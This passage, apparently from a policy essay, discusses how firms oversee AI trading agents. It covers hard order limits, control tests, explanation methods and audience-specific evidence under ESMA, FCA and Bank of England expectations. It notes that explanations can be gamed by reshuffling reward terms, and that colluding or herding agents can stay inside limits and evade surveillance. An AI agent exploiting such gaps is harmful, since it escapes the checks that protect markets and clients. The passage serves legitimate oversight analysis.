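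Firms need to test their controls directly, because none of these methods can show that a control works. To check an inventory limit of three units, the firm can submit an order for a fourth and see whether the system rejects it. ESMA expects firms to have "hard blocks", which traders can't override on their own or get around by splitting an order. If the largest permitted order is 100 units, the firm should also try splitting an order for 300 units into three orders of 100. The results of these tests don't depend on the agent's policy, so the firm doesn't need to understand the policy to trust the block.

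### Who needs which explanation?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that most existing requirements don't distinguish between audiences, although a consumer, a senior manager and a regulator need different explanations. The table applies this distinction to trading.

| Audience | Typical question | Useful evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the agent keep making this mistake? | Attributions and separate Q-values for each part of the reward | Whether a repair will work |
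| Risk manager | When does the agent take large positions? | A surrogate, its fidelity and stress tests | What the agent does in situations nobody tested |
| Client | Is the agent trading in my interest? | A reward split linked to actual payments | Whether the agent's forecasts are accurate |
| Supervisor | Can this agent harm the market, and can the firm stop it? | Order records, tests of controls and experiments on the agent | How it will interact with other firms' agents |

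Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest giving consumers counterfactual explanations, such as telling someone that they would have got a mortgage if their debt had been 15% lower. These explanations are less useful to a trading client than to a borrower, because a borrower may be able to reduce the debt, but a client can't change the order-book imbalance that made the agent buy.

More importantly, a reward split could show the client a conflict of interest. Suppose the agent trades with the client's money but the firm keeps the rebate. In the earlier example, buying was better than holding only because of the rebate, so by the agent's estimates the client would be better off if it held. An attribution would not show this conflict, because the rebate is part of the reward and not one of the agent's inputs.

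A firm's access to an agent also limits what it can explain. A firm that buys an agent from a vendor can fit a surrogate to the agent's recorded actions. If it can run the agent on altered inputs, it can also estimate Shapley values. It can't calculate integrated gradients without access to the network's gradients, or learn separate Q-values without the reward and a way to train on it. RTS 6 still holds the firm fully responsible for software it buys and requires it to have sufficient knowledge and documentation. If the firm expects to need a reward decomposition, it should therefore ask for one in the contract.

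### Are limits and tests enough?

Firms have a strong reason to rely on controls rather than explanations: a limit can stop an order before it reaches the exchange, while an agent can send thousands of orders before anyone reads an explanation of the first. If a faulty data feed makes the trading agent try to buy 1,000 units, a maximum order size of 100 blocks the order regardless of what caused it.

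Controls are also easier to check than explanations. A firm can test whether a prohibited order gets through, but nobody knows the correct attribution for a large network. A firm can make its agent appear less dependent on rebates by moving the rebates to another part of the reward, but this wouldn't get an oversized order past a block. If something goes wrong, complete records let investigators reconstruct what the firm did, even if they can't tell why the agent acted as it did.

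Limits mainly restrict the size, price and number of orders, and harmful trading can stay within them. The colluding speculators described by Dou and colleagues trade less than they would if they competed, so a maximum order size would not expose them. Market surveillance is meant to catch misconduct that limits miss, but a detector may recognise only the patterns its designers anticipated. The FCA also found that some firms focused their tests on whether algorithms operated properly and considered conduct risks more thoroughly only in post-trade surveillance.

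Explanations can help firms decide what to test. If a reward decomposition suggests that an agent buys mainly for rebates, the firm can test it in a simulated market without rebates. If a surrogate shows that the agent buys whenever bids outnumber offers, the firm can test it against a simulated spoofer. If the explanation is wrong, the firm has wasted a test. Relying on a wrong explanation instead of a limit could let a harmful order through, so there is good reason to put limits first and use explanations to improve the tests.

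Explanations may also help after a control has stopped the agent. Under RTS 6, a strategy that reaches its maximum number of repeated executions stays off until a designated person turns it back on. That person needs to know whether the agent was responding to a real change in the market or to a frozen price feed. An attribution that traces the agent's orders mainly to the frozen price would be a useful clue, which the person could confirm by checking the feed.

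Limits at each firm also do little to stop many firms trading in the same direction. If 50 agents can each sell 1,000 shares and all respond to the same signal, they can sell 50,000 shares at once without breaching any limit. The Bank of England committee warned that firms deciding whether to use agentic AI may not take full account of harm to others, such as sharper market movements. Breeden writes that the Bank is working with international counterparts on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd, and that this work could explore how the agents' objectives should take account of public policy.

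Supervisors could also collect surrogates from many firms and look for shared triggers, such as selling when volatility passes a certain level. These triggers might not appear in records of calm trading, just as the pricing agents' punishments did not appear in ordinary play, so firms would also need to fit the surrogates to simulated crashes.
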